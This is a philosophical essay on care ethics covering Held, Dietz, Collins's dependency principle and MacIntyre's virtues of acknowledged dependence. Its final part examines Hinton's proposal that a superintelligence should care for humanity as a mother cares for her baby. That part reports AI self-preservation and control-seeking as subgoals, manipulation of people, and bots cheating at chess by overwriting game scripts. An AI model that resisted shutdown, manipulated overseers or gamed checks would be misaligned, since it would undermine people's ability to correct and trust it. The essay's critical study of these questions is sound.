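This argument from survival proves less than Held wants. Children also need farmers to survive, and nobody thinks farming is the basis of ethics. Held has a better argument for her claim that care is also the more inclusive value. A law that gives people rights is of little use if their fellow citizens don't care whether anyone respects those rights. Before people can treat each other justly as members of one society, they must care enough about each other to think of themselves as belonging to one.

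The political philosopher Brian Barry argues that justice and care don't really conflict. Rules that free and equal people could all accept would allow parents to favour their own children, and within those rules people can be as caring as they like. Held replies that care and justice sometimes recommend different things in the same case, and denies that justice must always win. She gives justice priority in the law and care priority among family and friends, though she thinks neither should be wholly absent.

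Held's own example of child custody is awkward for this division. Two divorcing parents live far apart, and a court must decide which parent the child will live with. One has the higher income, but the other has done most of the childcare and has the child's trust. Held thinks care is a better guide here than the parents' competing rights, even though a court is deciding. So the kind of institution can't always settle which value comes first, and Held doesn't offer a general rule for the cases in between.

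### Can a mother and child be a model for citizens?

Mary Dietz had already raised a serious difficulty for this way of thinking about politics, though Held was not her target. In *Citizenship with a Feminist Face*, a reprint of a 1985 essay, Dietz (1998) criticises the political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain, who wanted feminists to bring the outlook of mothers into public life. Dietz points out that a mother has far more power than her child, who needs her far more than she needs him, and that their bond is intimate and exclusive. Democratic citizens try to deal with each other as equals, and they govern alongside people they will mostly never meet. Dietz thinks love loses its meaning when anyone tries to spread it over a whole population. As a model for citizens, she prefers Aristotle's idea of friendship or, better still, the mutual respect that the philosopher Hannah Arendt described.

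Her best argument is that an enlightened despot, a welfare state and a democratic republic could all keep children safe. Anyone who judges governments only by whether they preserve and nurture life therefore has no reason to prefer the democracy that Elshtain herself wanted.

Dietz and Elshtain also disagree about Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which Antigone defies King Creon's order that nobody may bury her brother. Elshtain sides with Antigone, whom she sees as defending the family against the state. Dietz notes that Antigone's sister Ismene loved their brother too, but begged Antigone to stay at home and keep quiet. Dietz thinks Antigone differs from Ismene because she acts as a citizen and defends the customs of her city against a tyrant. Dietz grants that motherhood may bring women into politics, as it did for the American group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, but says that once there they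 have to treat other people as fellow citizens and not as their children.

The philosopher Ann Cudd made a similar complaint, saying that she was not a child and did not want to be thought of as one. Held replies that she offered the mothering relation as an exercise of the imagination to correct the habit of seeing everyone as an independent bargainer, and never meant it to replace every other way of thinking about citizens. Someone who is very ill, or doesn't understand the facts behind a decision, may do better to ask how she would want a person who cared about her to treat her. Adults can also use their memories of how their parents humiliated them to design welfare offices that don't humiliate people. Held adds that good mothering encourages a child to think and act for himself.

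This is a reasonable defence of the model for hospitals and welfare offices, but it doesn't answer Dietz's objection about the despot. A government could look after the sick with great tenderness and never hold an election. Held can condemn such a government because she also believes in equality and political rights, but she takes these from the ethics of justice. The objection has less force against Kittay, since doulia doesn't require citizens to behave like mothers and children. They can be equals who jointly support the people who do the mothering. Dietz's point would also apply to humans in the care of a superintelligence, because they could be safe and healthy and still have no say in how they lived.

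### Collins's dependency principle

Collins (2015), in *The Core of Care Ethics*, tries to give care ethics what it has lacked, a precise statement of its central moral claim. Her slogan is that "dependency relationships generate responsibilities". In its brief form, her dependency principle gives a moral agent, A, a responsibility towards a moral person, B, when:

1. B has an important interest that remains unfulfilled,
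2. A is sufficiently capable of fulfilling it, and
3. the most effective measure A could take to fulfil it would not be too costly.

A's responsibility is weightier still if A's most effective measure would also cost less than anyone else's.

Suppose snow has closed the road through a valley. The village shop has plenty of supplies, but some people can't get to it. Anna lives next to the shop and can travel only on foot, while Ben has a tractor.

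| Who needs help | Cost to Anna, on foot | Cost to Ben, by tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's neighbour, who has run out of heart tablets | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A family two miles up the valley, with no baby formula left | 4 hours through deep snow | 30 minutes |
| An old man six miles up, with no heating oil | She can't get there | 1 hour |

Anna and Ben both have a responsibility to take the tablets to Anna's neighbour, but Anna's is stronger because she could do it more easily. Four hours in deep snow to help the family may be too much to ask of Anna, and if so, only Ben has to go. Anna can't reach the old man, so she owes him nothing. Ben can reach him in an hour, so Ben must take him the oil, even if the two have never met.

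Before Ben bought the tractor, he was no better able to help than Anna, and like her he owed the old man nothing. He owes more now because he can do more without taking on an unfair burden, not because he has since made a promise or become anyone's friend. A superintelligence would be in Ben's position towards almost everyone alive, if it counted as a moral agent.

Collins's dependency relationship requires much less than Noddings's caring relationship, since Ben needn't be engrossed in the old man's troubles. In a review, *Stephanie Collins, The Core of Care Ethics*, Engster classes Collins's principle as a version of the principle of rescue or assistance. That makes it less distinctive, since people who have never heard of care ethics also believe in rescuing others when it is easy. But it covers strangers, whom Noddings had trouble accounting for, and Collins extends it to groups as large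 as nation-states. If Ben had to make more trips than one man could manage, the whole village might have a duty to clear the road.

If costs are counted narrowly, Collins's condition about the lowest cost can give more responsibility to people who have already given up a lot to care for others. A woman who has left her job to nurse her father would lose no wages by also taking in an aunt, while her brother, who still has a job, would lose his, so the responsibility would fall more heavily on her. Collins wants everyone, not only the usual carers, to see caring as their own responsibility. A fairer count would include the woman's exhaustion and the pension she is not earning, and doulia would oblige other people to compensate her for some of these losses. By the same principle, if the valley relies on Ben every winter, his neighbours should at least pay for his diesel.

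## What are the virtues of acknowledged dependence?

By Collins's principle, Ben must take heating oil up the valley because an old man is cold and Ben can easily reach him. Alasdair MacIntyre would add that Ben owed help long before the snow fell, because other people had fed him, taught him to talk and nursed him when he was ill. In *Dependent Rational Animals*, MacIntyre argues that human beings live well only among people who give and receive help without keeping track of who owes what. This takes certain character traits, which he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence.

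The book marked a change in MacIntyre's view of ethics and biology. In *After Virtue* (1981), his most famous work, he had tried to revive Aristotle's ethics without Aristotle's biology. He explained the virtues as qualities people need to do well in shared activities, such as playing in an orchestra. *Still Waiting for Benedict*, in First Things, reports that he later decided he had been wrong to think ethics could be independent of biology.

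### From dolphins to people

MacIntyre starts with dolphins, which the reviewer in First Things thought he discussed too much. He argues that dolphins have intentions and act for reasons, although they have no language. For example, a dolphin chases a fish in order to eat it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he also points out that dolphins and gorillas pursue what is good for them in company with each other. The article also says he credits these animals with speech, but his argument requires only that they have reasons without it.

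Similarly, a small child who reaches for a biscuit because she wants it has a reason, but she can't yet ask whether it is a good one. MacIntyre thinks human reasoning grows out of abilities like these and continues to depend on them.

If all goes well, the child becomes what MacIntyre calls an independent practical reasoner, someone who can judge for herself what to do and explain her judgement to others. She must be able to stand back from her desires and imagine different futures she could realistically bring about. Her parents teach her that what she wants may not be good for her, and they have to keep teaching her this even when she has a tantrum in a supermarket. Quiliconi (2026), in *Flourishing within vulnerability*, notes that MacIntyre draws here on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, and that MacIntyre thinks people become truly independent only if they acknowledge their dependence.

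Adults still need other people to help them reason. Suppose a man tells a friend that he is turning down a job abroad for his children's sake, and she reminds him that they have left home. He must find a better reason or admit that he is afraid to go. People are bad at noticing their own motives, so MacIntyre thinks they depend on friends who will question their reasons.

People depend on others when their bodies fail. MacIntyre places everyone on a single scale of disability, along which people move during their lives, often without warning. He concludes that human beings can flourish only within networks of giving and receiving, by which he means families, schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods whose members meet one another's needs. Such a network lasts only if enough of its members have two kinds of virtue. They need courage, justice and temperance to think and act for themselves, and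 the virtues of acknowledged dependence for the times when they or others can't manage.

MacIntyre's discussion of dolphins matters least to this argument. Someone who thinks only humans have reasons can still agree that children learn to reason from the people who look after them. It is harder to show that a person who needs this network of carers also has a duty to keep it going, and MacIntyre relies on the idea of debt to do so.

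### Debts to people who cannot collect them

Most people can't repay the people they owe most. Their parents die, and their teachers move on to other pupils. MacIntyre says that a person may have to give to people who will never give her anything, and to give far more than she received. How much she owes depends largely on how much they need. A woman who was a healthy, easy child may have a son who needs care day and night, and she can't refuse him on the grounds that he has already had his share.

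This is indirect reciprocity, as in Kittay's doulia, but MacIntyre doesn't expect what people give and receive to balance. *Flourishing in the Rarámuri-Pogótuame* presents kórima, a custom of the Rarámuri, an indigenous people of northern Mexico, as a real case of the giving that MacIntyre describes. In the article, the Jesuit missionary Enrique Mireles explains that kórima isn't almsgiving. A man shares his food, and when he is out in the hills, other Rarámuri whom he has never helped will share theirs with him. Kórima fits MacIntyre's account well, except that Mireles says people share knowing they will need help later, which sounds a little like insurance.

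MacIntyre wants people to give without calculating what they will get back. *Networks of Giving and Receiving in an Organizational Context* (Bernacchio, 2018) describes such networks as non-calculative. An article from LSE points out the paradox that these relationships benefit their members precisely because the members attend to each other's needs and not to their own benefit. If villagers helped only those likely to return the favour, they would help a young farmer with a broken leg but stop helping a man who developed dementia, just when he needed them most. Everyone would know that this could happen to them, so nobody could rely on the others.

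Giving without calculation needn't be reckless. A person can't give what she doesn't have, so MacIntyre also praises hard work, thrift and good judgement about whom to help. A blog post, *MacIntyre* (2013), quotes his claim that market relationships last only if they rest on local relationships in which people give without calculating. Employers, for example, rely on workers whom other people raised without charging them for it.

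### Just generosity

Justice usually means giving people what one owes them, and generosity means giving them more. MacIntyre thinks that help for someone in need often has to be both just and generous, and he calls this virtue "just generosity". The giver owes the help, so it would be unjust to withhold it. But she also owes it to the person to help warmly, so a son who changes his father's sheets on time but in icy silence has not given him all that he owes him.

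MacIntyre couldn't find a word for this virtue in traditional ethics. According to InfoVaticana's *Who is my neighbor?* (2025), the closest he came was a Lakota word, *wancantognaka*, which describes people who recognise their responsibilities to family and tribe and express this by giving freely, offering thanks and honouring others in ceremonies. His philosophical source is Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who held that one act can display several virtues. Someone who feeds a hungry neighbour may be acting justly, generously, kindly and out of pity. MacIntyre thinks children have to learn to act in all these ways at once.

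One difficulty is that nobody can feel affection on command. MacIntyre replies that people can train their feelings as well as their conduct. The son can't decide to feel tender this evening, but he might become less resentful over some months, especially if he talks to his father while he works.

Someone with the virtue of just generosity treats a stranger's urgent need as reason enough to help. MacIntyre says that to ask for a further reason, such as how helping would benefit oneself, "is itself a sign of defective virtue". Yet he defends the virtues by arguing that people need them to flourish, which looks like a further reason of that kind. MacIntyre (2008) helps with this difficulty in *What More Needs to Be Said?* by distinguishing the standpoint of a person deciding what to do from that of an observer asking what makes human lives go well. A generous woman pulling a boy out of a river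 isn't thinking about whether generous people live better lives, though an observer may conclude that they do.

The reviewer in First Things was still uneasy because MacIntyre calls self-sacrifice as much of a vice as selfishness. The reviewer, writing as a Christian, thinks people sometimes have to give up something good for someone else's sake and that this is a real loss. MacIntyre thinks that in a true community the other person's good becomes part of one's own. This is believable of a mother who gives up her evenings to help her daughter through her exams, but less so of a woman who ruins her health nursing a husband who will never recover. It seems more honest to say that the wife has sacrificed something.

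### Misericordia

Just generosity belongs mainly to lasting relationships. For strangers in trouble, MacIntyre turns to what Aquinas called misericordia. Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Misericordia* gives Aquinas's definition in MacIntyre's wording, as sorrow over another person's distress just insofar as one understands that distress as one's own. MacIntyre sometimes translates misericordia as "pity" but warns readers to leave out the condescension that the English word suggests.

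For Aquinas, misericordia, or mercy, is part of charity, the love of God and neighbour. The Lamp's *Alasdair MacIntyre's Work of Mercy* quotes Aquinas as saying that through it people supply what their neighbour needs. MacIntyre thinks non-believers can have this virtue too. Church Life Journal reports him as saying that charity in the form of mercy is visibly at work in the secular world, and that mercy is a virtue whether or not one accepts the theology. Mercy also extends beyond any one community and so brings outsiders into new relationships.

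In *A. MacIntyre's Views on Animal Rationality*, Mendonsa describes an example MacIntyre borrows from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius. Anyone who saw that a child had fallen into a well would be distressed and try to help, without first asking whose child it was. If the need is urgent and extreme, the helper sets no limit in advance on what she will do. MacIntyre makes an exception for people who have brought their misfortune on themselves by deliberate wrongdoing.

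Mendonsa treats misericordia and just generosity as the same virtue, but a person can have one without the other. For example, a man may be devoted to his neighbours and indifferent to a refugee at the bus station. Mendonsa also infers from the child in the well that every moral tradition implicitly values misericordia. This inference is too strong, because a person could feel a pang of alarm and keep walking. MacIntyre counts misericordia as a virtue only when reason guides the feeling.

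MacIntyre's account deals with strangers more easily than Noddings's does, because a helper can owe a stranger something even if he has no earlier tie to her and doesn't respond to her.

### Receiving well

In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the magnanimous or great-souled man, who deserves great honours and knows it. He likes to do favours but is ashamed to receive them, because he thinks the giver is superior to the receiver. If he has to accept a favour, he repays it with a bigger one, so that the other man is in his debt. He remembers the people he has helped but forgets those who have helped him.

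MacIntyre thinks Aristotle's magnanimous man suffers from an illusion of self-sufficiency. Somebody must have cared for him as a baby, even if he chooses not to remember it. In his preface, MacIntyre contrasts him with Aquinas, who wrote a prayer asking that he might gladly share what he had with people in need and humbly ask for what he needed from people who had it. A defender could reply that Aristotle was discussing favours between adult citizens, and that he says elsewhere that nobody can fully repay his parents. But then the magnanimous man's character leads him to forget a debt he can never repay.

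MacIntyre describes a good receiver of care as grateful without letting gratitude become a burden, courteous to a graceless giver, patient with an inadequate one, and truthful about needing help. Suppose a man has had a stroke. His brother sighs while driving him to hospital, and his daughter cooks him bad meals. If he felt his gratitude as a burden, he might refuse lifts he couldn't repay. If he was rude about the sighing or the meals, his brother and daughter might come less often. If he insisted that he could manage the stairs, he might fall and need far more help. These virtues therefore benefit his helpers as well as him, which supports Kittay's claim that people have a duty to receive care graciously.

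Someone who learns to be patient with a clumsy helper may also put up with a cruel one. MacIntyre knows that networks of giving and receiving are also hierarchies of power. In a passage that For Work / Against Work reproduces, he says these hierarchies can be "instruments of domination and deprivation" and often keep people from what is good for them. A woman who relies on one carer may keep quiet about rough treatment because she is afraid, and an onlooker may admire her silence as courtesy. She needs justice as well as patience, and she probably needs another carer.

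In *Be a burden*, Frush (2024) applies MacIntyre's ideas to seriously ill people. While training in palliative care, he found that many patients struggled to say what they most wanted, but were sure they didn't want to become a burden. Frush thinks doctors should gently question this fear and help patients find "the courage to receive". He bases this on one year of his own experience with patients. He also says doctors shouldn't offer glib comfort to people who have nobody to rely on. A patient may also be right that his daughter is exhausted, in which case more courage on his part won't be enough, because she needs more help too.

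People owe gratitude to many helpers they never meet. MacIntyre remarks that academics thank colleagues and funders in their prefaces, but hardly ever the cleaners and security guards who keep their universities running, or the farm workers and lorry drivers who get food to them. He includes himself in this criticism. In *Gratitude and Human Flourishing*, Lear (2024) also gives gratitude a central place in a good life, partly to correct the aristocratic outlook in Aristotle's ethics.

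### Speaking for someone who cannot

Some people can neither give anything back nor say what they need. In a passage reposted on Upcarta, MacIntyre describes the tiring physical work of caring for them, with its bedpans, vomit and dirty sheets. He also describes the role of the proxy, who speaks for the disabled person as he would have spoken for himself if he still could. Anyone might one day need such a proxy, whom MacIntyre calls a "second self", much as Aristotle called a friend another self.

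A proxy has to know the person he speaks for. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia spends her days in front of a television, and an old friend tells the staff that she always hated television and would want the radio. The friend is relying on what he knows about her, rather than on his own preferences or those of most residents. *Designing for the Vulnerable* (Proulx, 2018) suggests that designers should act as proxies for vulnerable users and treat their dependence as socially normal. This might well produce better bathrooms, but a designer who has never met the woman can only guess whether she would prefer the radio.

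MacIntyre's standard works best for people who could once speak. Kittay's daughter Sesha never could, so nobody can ask what she would say if she were still able to. Kittay can report what delights and upsets her daughter, and after a lifetime together she is probably right. But her report is an interpretation, and Sesha never expressed earlier wishes that could be used to check it.

MacIntyre says that some people are so disabled that they can only ever be passive members of a community. He wants other members to value them regardless of injury or illness, and to think "I might have been that individual". He adds that such people teach those around them what it means to be wholly responsible for someone else. *Why Care for the Severely Disabled?* (2014) identifies four reasons in MacIntyre's book for caring for these people and argues that three are inadequate and the fourth is incomplete.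 It traces these problems to his view that communities are built on shared practices, since people who can't take part in those practices don't naturally belong.

The appeal to what disabled people teach looks weak because it makes their place depend on being useful. It gives someone who has already learned the lesson no further reason to look after them. The thought "I might have been that individual" is a better reason. It resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that MacIntyre's people know they are healthy and think about someone who isn't. But it still explains the disabled person's claim to care by the healthy person's luck. MacIntyre's simplest answer may be that the disabled person's need is enough reason to care for them, though this will satisfy only people who already have the virtue of just generosity.

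### Why the family and the state fall short

Parents, especially those with a severely disabled child, need schools, doctors, paid work, and someone to take over when they are ill. MacIntyre therefore thinks a family does well only if the community around it does.

A modern state has far more money, and MacIntyre accepts that it provides important public goods. But he thinks members of a network must work out together what they need and who will provide it, and the state gives them little chance to do so. In his 2008 replies to critics, MacIntyre says citizens vote between alternatives that elites have chosen, and are rarely more than spectators. He adds that schools don't prepare children to deliberate together about how to live. The labour market makes matters worse, because firms and governments that have to cut costs treat workers as disposable and give them no say in who bears the losses.

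MacIntyre looks instead to local communities, larger than a family and much smaller than most states. He thinks people who can work should each receive in proportion to what they contribute. He adapts Karl Marx's slogan for relations between those who can give and those who depend on them most, so that people give according to their ability and receive, as far as possible, according to their need. This comes close to the principle that Kittay wanted to add to Rawls's theory. But a poor village that followed it would still need a way to pay for a child who needs round-the-clock care, and would probably need the state's help.

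### Do such communities exist?

The reviewer in First Things complains that MacIntyre says too little about where to find these communities or how to create them. He also observes that the ancient Greek city-states, which seem to be MacIntyre's model for them, were chaotic and in many ways unjust. He would prefer a politics that treats citizens fairly without trying to be a large family.

In his 2008 replies, MacIntyre cites real cases, including farming cooperatives in Donegal, the city of Bologna under Communist rule, the Indian state of Kerala, and the Jesuit missions among the Guarani people of eighteenth-century Paraguay. Kerala has more than thirty million inhabitants, so he evidently doesn't use "local" to mean only small communities. He uses these cases to show that a community can make markets serve its common good, and they are reasonable evidence for that. He doesn't say whether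 people there looked after their disabled neighbours better than people elsewhere did.

Local communities can also be cruel. A man whom the whole village dislikes may do better with a distant office that processes his claim without knowing him. MacIntyre admits that such communities are prone to narrowness and to prejudice against outsiders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* notes that he has refused the label "communitarian", which others often give him. Church Life Journal stresses that MacIntyre expects people to belong to several networks and to move between them, which would give the unpopular man somewhere else to go. MacIntyre also offers a basis for criticising a bad community in *Dependent Rational Animals*, where he writes that the flourishing of its least able members is an important index of the flourishing of the whole.

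The absence of rights from MacIntyre's theory troubled Shrader-Frechette. In 2008 MacIntyre conceded that he had been too negative about rights. He still denied that an argument can start from the claim that individuals simply have them, but he allowed that people could work out what rights everyone should have from the common good and from what justice and generosity require. This seems to leave open who would decide, which might reasonably concern people such as the widows of Kabul.

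### Does it all rest on a theory of human nature?

MacIntyre holds that questions about how to act have true answers only because human beings have a purpose that belongs to their nature. Many philosophers deny that any such purpose exists, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who believed in one have often disagreed about what it was, sometimes to the point of war.

Much of the book doesn't depend on this claim. Children learn to reason from the people who care for them, and anyone can have a stroke, whether or not the claim is true. But accepting these facts doesn't commit anyone to MacIntyre's ethics. *Taking Embodiment Seriously in Ethics and Political Philosophy* separates modest claims about human bodies, which many ethical theories can accept, from the stronger claim that dependence forces everyone to adopt an ethics centred on relationships. A utilitarian,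 who wants as much welfare as possible, could accept everything MacIntyre says about illness and conclude only that governments should spend more on nurses.

*Vulnerability as a normative concept* raises a related doubt about whether vulnerability can create obligations. A vulnerable person is at risk of harm, while a person in need already lacks something. A healthy man is vulnerable to a stroke, but he doesn't need anyone to feed him today. MacIntyre can accept this, because he bases what people owe mainly on need. He uses shared vulnerability instead to make healthy people see that the needy are not a separate class.

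Mendonsa thinks that this shared condition also protects MacIntyre from the charge of moral relativism. Critics had complained that if people can reason only within a tradition, nobody can say that one tradition is better than another. Mendonsa replies that people in every tradition have some common ground, since they are all born helpless and may fall ill. But this common ground doesn't settle much. Friedrich Nietzsche was born helpless too, yet MacIntyre treats him as the great example of a man who cut himself off from relationships of giving and receiving. MacIntyre admits that he can't refute Nietzsche on Nietzsche's own terms.

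### Who does the giving?

Feminist philosophers had been writing about dependence for years before MacIntyre did. He credits them, and Quiliconi quotes his remark that their work was only beginning to affect mainstream moral philosophy. He could have made more use of their work himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he writes about mothers throughout his discussion of parenting without explaining why. Kittay would ask how caregiving affects the mother's sleep and wages. MacIntyre describes the dirty work of care more frankly than most philosophers, but says little about how a community should divide it.

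MacIntyre's adapted version of Marx's slogan offers a reply. If people should give according to their ability, a healthy brother can't leave their father's care to his sister. In practice, he may say that she is better at it, which is probably true if she has done all the work for ten years. MacIntyre could answer that everyone needs the virtue of just generosity and that the brother will acquire it only with practice. But Kittay's account is more useful here because she also says what other people owe the sister in the meantime.

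### A giver who was never dependent

MacIntyre's argument relies heavily on the giver's own dependence on others. She owes help because she has received it. She also understands what the other person is going through. MacIntyre wants adults to recognise in children what they once were, and healthy people to recognise in the sick what they have been and may be again. And she has an interest in maintaining the network of giving and receiving, because she will probably need it. None of this would apply to a giver who had never depended on anyone and never would.

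Such a giver could still notice that a stranger was in need. MacIntyre says that need is a sufficient reason to help, but he means for someone who already has the virtue of just generosity. He thinks people acquire their virtues through the care and teaching of others, and his account doesn't explain how anyone could acquire just generosity in another way.

Aquinas considered a version of this problem in the *Summa Theologiae*. He says people feel another's distress as their own either because they love him or because the same thing could happen to them. This is why the old and the weak are quicker to pity, while people who think they are too powerful to suffer are slower. Aquinas believes God can't suffer but is still merciful, and he explains this mercy by love alone. So he allows for mercy from a being that has never needed anything.

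A superintelligence would never have been a baby or had a fever. If it had learned to reason from what people wrote, it might owe them something, as a pupil owes a teacher. But it couldn't truthfully think, looking at a man in a hospital bed, that it had once been in his position. MacIntyre's appeal to shared vulnerability would give it no reason to help him, so the reason would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from something like the love that Aquinas attributed to God.

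## Could a superintelligence care for humanity as a mother cares for a child?

A superintelligence would have no memory of being helpless, but its builders might still be able to make it care about people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says this is the only way he currently sees for humanity to live alongside one. He compares the superintelligence to a mother and humanity to her baby.

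Hinton made the comparison in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. As Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), he told the audience that the right model was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He put the comparison more plainly in a remark that appears in Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026): "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." In October 2026 he returned to the idea in Vienna, in a lecture that TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) had announced as a new way to frame the problem of coexistence. His talks and interviews add up to roughly this argument:

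1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people, and those that act on their own will try to stay alive and gain more control.
2. People will not be able to keep such systems permanently subservient.
3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.
4. The baby can do this because its mother cares about it.
5. Developers could make AI systems care about people, as a separate matter from making them intelligent.
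6. An AI that cared about people would not want to stop caring, even if it could.

Hinton concludes that developers should try to build AI that cares about people more than it cares about itself.

### Must human control fail?

Hinton calls survival and control "subgoals" because they help with almost any other goal. An AI that runs a hospital can't treat patients if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. He thinks a much more intelligent system could also manage people easily. Boran (2026) recalls him suggesting that it could handle them as an adult handles a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets.

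There is some evidence that AI systems pursue goals in ways their makers don't want. Rogelberg's 2025 article mentions a study in which AI bots cheated at chess by overwriting the game's scripts. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) also reports a July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models acted more or less on their own. Such cases make control look difficult, but they don't show that it must fail against a superintelligence, since nobody has yet had to control one.

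The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, rejects his proposal. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, an earlier interview with Issues in Science and Technology, she said that tools "don't have independent values" and that developers must be responsible for them. Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025) reports her reply at Ai4 that humans must remain in control from the beginning. She called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency".

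Li's view is good advice about what to build, since nobody would need a motherly machine if nobody built machines with goals of their own. It is less convincing as a description of AI, because a system that acts on its own for hours isn't a tool in the way a hammer is. But Li has noticed that a baby has very little agency to preserve, which Hinton's image leaves out.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of LeCun's own. LeCun wants engineers to design AI so that it can only work towards objectives people give it, within guardrails built into its architecture. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of these guardrails, and compared them to the drives of animals.

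LeCun's two guardrails, submission and empathy, can conflict. A mother who takes scissors away from her toddler acts from empathy, but she isn't submitting to him. If submission always came first, the machine would be more like a devoted servant than a mother. Hinton doubts that such a machine would remain a servant. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because people can fire an assistant but not their mother.

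### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby has a great deal of control over when his mother acts but very little over what she does. His crying can get her out of bed at three in the morning, and then she decides whether he needs milk, a clean nappy or a doctor. If she decides wrongly, all he can do is go on crying. People living with a superintelligence would want to correct its mistakes as well as get its attention.

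The baby is not the only example, since a man with dementia may still get his daughter to rearrange her week. Ministers also direct officials who know far more than they do, but they can rely on laws and salaries. The baby suits Hinton's purpose because it has no such means of influence. It shows that someone with no other power may be safe if a stronger person cares about him, which is less than "control" but is all that Hinton's argument requires.

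The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023) writes in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* that a parent's task is to take a creature who can't make its own decisions and turn it into one who can. A mother who still chose her son's clothes when he was thirty would have failed at this, however safe she had kept him. Hinton's image fits this account of parenthood badly, because the babies in it never grow up and most of the people he has in mind are already adults.

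Gopnik's account also suggests a better aim. She says that carers recognise that another person has different goals, which may even conflict with their own, and still help him get what he needs to pursue those goals. A good teacher helps a pupil form ambitions that the teacher doesn't share. A superintelligence that cared in this way would keep people alive and also help them carry out their own plans.

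### Why mothers care

Mothers and their young have a conflict of interest. Gopnik points out that a mammal mother loses the calories she puts into milk. Yet she can't reproduce successfully unless her young survive. Evolution resolved the conflict with genetic, neural and hormonal mechanisms that lead mothers to put their babies' needs before their own.

Once these mechanisms existed, evolution could extend them to other relationships. Prairie vole fathers look after both their young and their mates, and experiments have found that their care for mates depends on much the same genes and chemicals as maternal care. Human fathers, grandparents and unrelated carers show bodily changes similar to a mother's when they actively look after a baby, and these changes seem to make them more likely to keep doing so. Gopnik concludes that "we love them because we care for them", not the other way round.

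This gives Hinton some support. Evolution has produced creatures that put a weaker being first even when doing so leaves them worse off, and the tendency has spread well beyond mothers. LeCun similarly suggested in his post that people's drive to protect small, helpless animals may be a side effect of their drive to look after their own children.

Evolution favoured maternal care because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Nothing similar makes an AI's success depend on whether people flourish. Companies decide which systems to build, and in Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), Hinton himself expects the race between them to produce very capable AI that isn't nice to people. He compares this race to the rivalry between bands of chimps that, he says, left humans loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other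 tribe".

If developers instead had an AI look after people, it might not come to love them. A new father's hormones change because he has inherited a body that responds to babies, but a neural network changes with practice only if someone keeps training it, and it changes in whatever direction the training rewards. If the training rewarded signs of affection, the system might become very good at showing them without feeling any affection. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects more generally that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack.

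Another problem is how to extend care from one baby to eight billion people. Gopnik warns that intense devotion to one's own family can turn into indifference or even hostility towards outsiders. If two rival countries each built an AI devoted to their own citizens, they might still go to war, even if both AIs cared for those citizens well. News.at reports that Hinton, speaking in Vienna, proposed that countries share techniques for making AI benevolent without revealing how their most intelligent systems work. This could help each country build a caring AI, but it wouldn't settle whom the AI cared for.

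Maternal care is also less dependable than Hinton's image suggests. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that a mother's commitment depends on her circumstances, especially whether she has help. Parents in eighteenth-century Europe left enormous numbers of babies at foundling homes, where very many died. Tamarin monkeys raise their young with help from other group members, and mothers who lack this help are more likely to abandon a newborn. Gopnik cites Hrdy's later work for the related point that many people looked after each child in early human history.

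A superintelligence would not go hungry or have to raise a baby without a grandmother's help, so it might never face the pressures that overwhelm human mothers. It could still have other goals that competed with looking after people. Developers who copied maternal care faithfully would be copying a kind of care that sometimes fails when it requires too great a sacrifice.

### Is care a female instinct?

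Many readers have disliked the word "maternal". Boran calls Hinton's view of motherhood dated, and reports the criticism that maternal instinct is mythologised and doesn't fit the varied realities of pregnancy, birth and caregiving. Some of the gendered language comes from journalists such as Rogelberg, who described the proposal as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity.

Gopnik's evidence supports the critics, since fathers and unrelated adults develop similar attachments by caring for children. Care ethicists such as Held and Noddings had already moved away from such language. Hinton could speak of parents instead of mothers and keep every step of his argument, but he would still have to give up the suggestion that care is an instinct engineers could install once and then leave alone. If a carer's commitment depends on practice and support, developers would have to keep checking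 it for as long as the system ran.

Boran would rather have governance and accountability than AI mothers. Hinton also wants governance, and in Vienna he called for an authority that would keep dangerous chatbots off the market, much as regulators do with medicines. But he expects that people will eventually be unable to dismiss a superintelligence, and so will need it to care about them. Boran's side sees the prospect of a machine that nobody can dismiss as a good reason not to build one.

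### How would anyone build it?

Hinton's advice so far is mostly about what an AI should learn first. According to News.at, he wants developers to choose training data so that a system sees no bad behaviour until it knows enough about good behaviour to tell the difference. He asked his audience in New York whether they would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Developers now train models on nearly everything and then use human feedback to suppress bad tendencies, which he compares to painting over a rusty car.

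This is a reasonable idea, and developers could test it by training similar models on the same material in different orders. But reading only good books doesn't by itself give a child a reason to care about the people in them. Similarly, a model might learn to recognise kindness perfectly but treat it as just another fact about people.

Hinton admits that little of this work exists. When asked in November 2025 whether anyone had begun it, he answered, "Not really." In late May 2026 he was still complaining that nobody was putting much effort into making AI that cares about people.

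### Would a caring AI keep its care?

A superintelligence could probably alter its own programming, so it might be able to remove a maternal instinct that got in its way. In Rogelberg's 2025 article, Hinton says that most caring AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct" because they would not want people to die. Similarly, an exhausted mother would refuse a pill that let her sleep through her baby's crying for ever, because she judges the offer by what she cares about now and can see what would happen to the baby.

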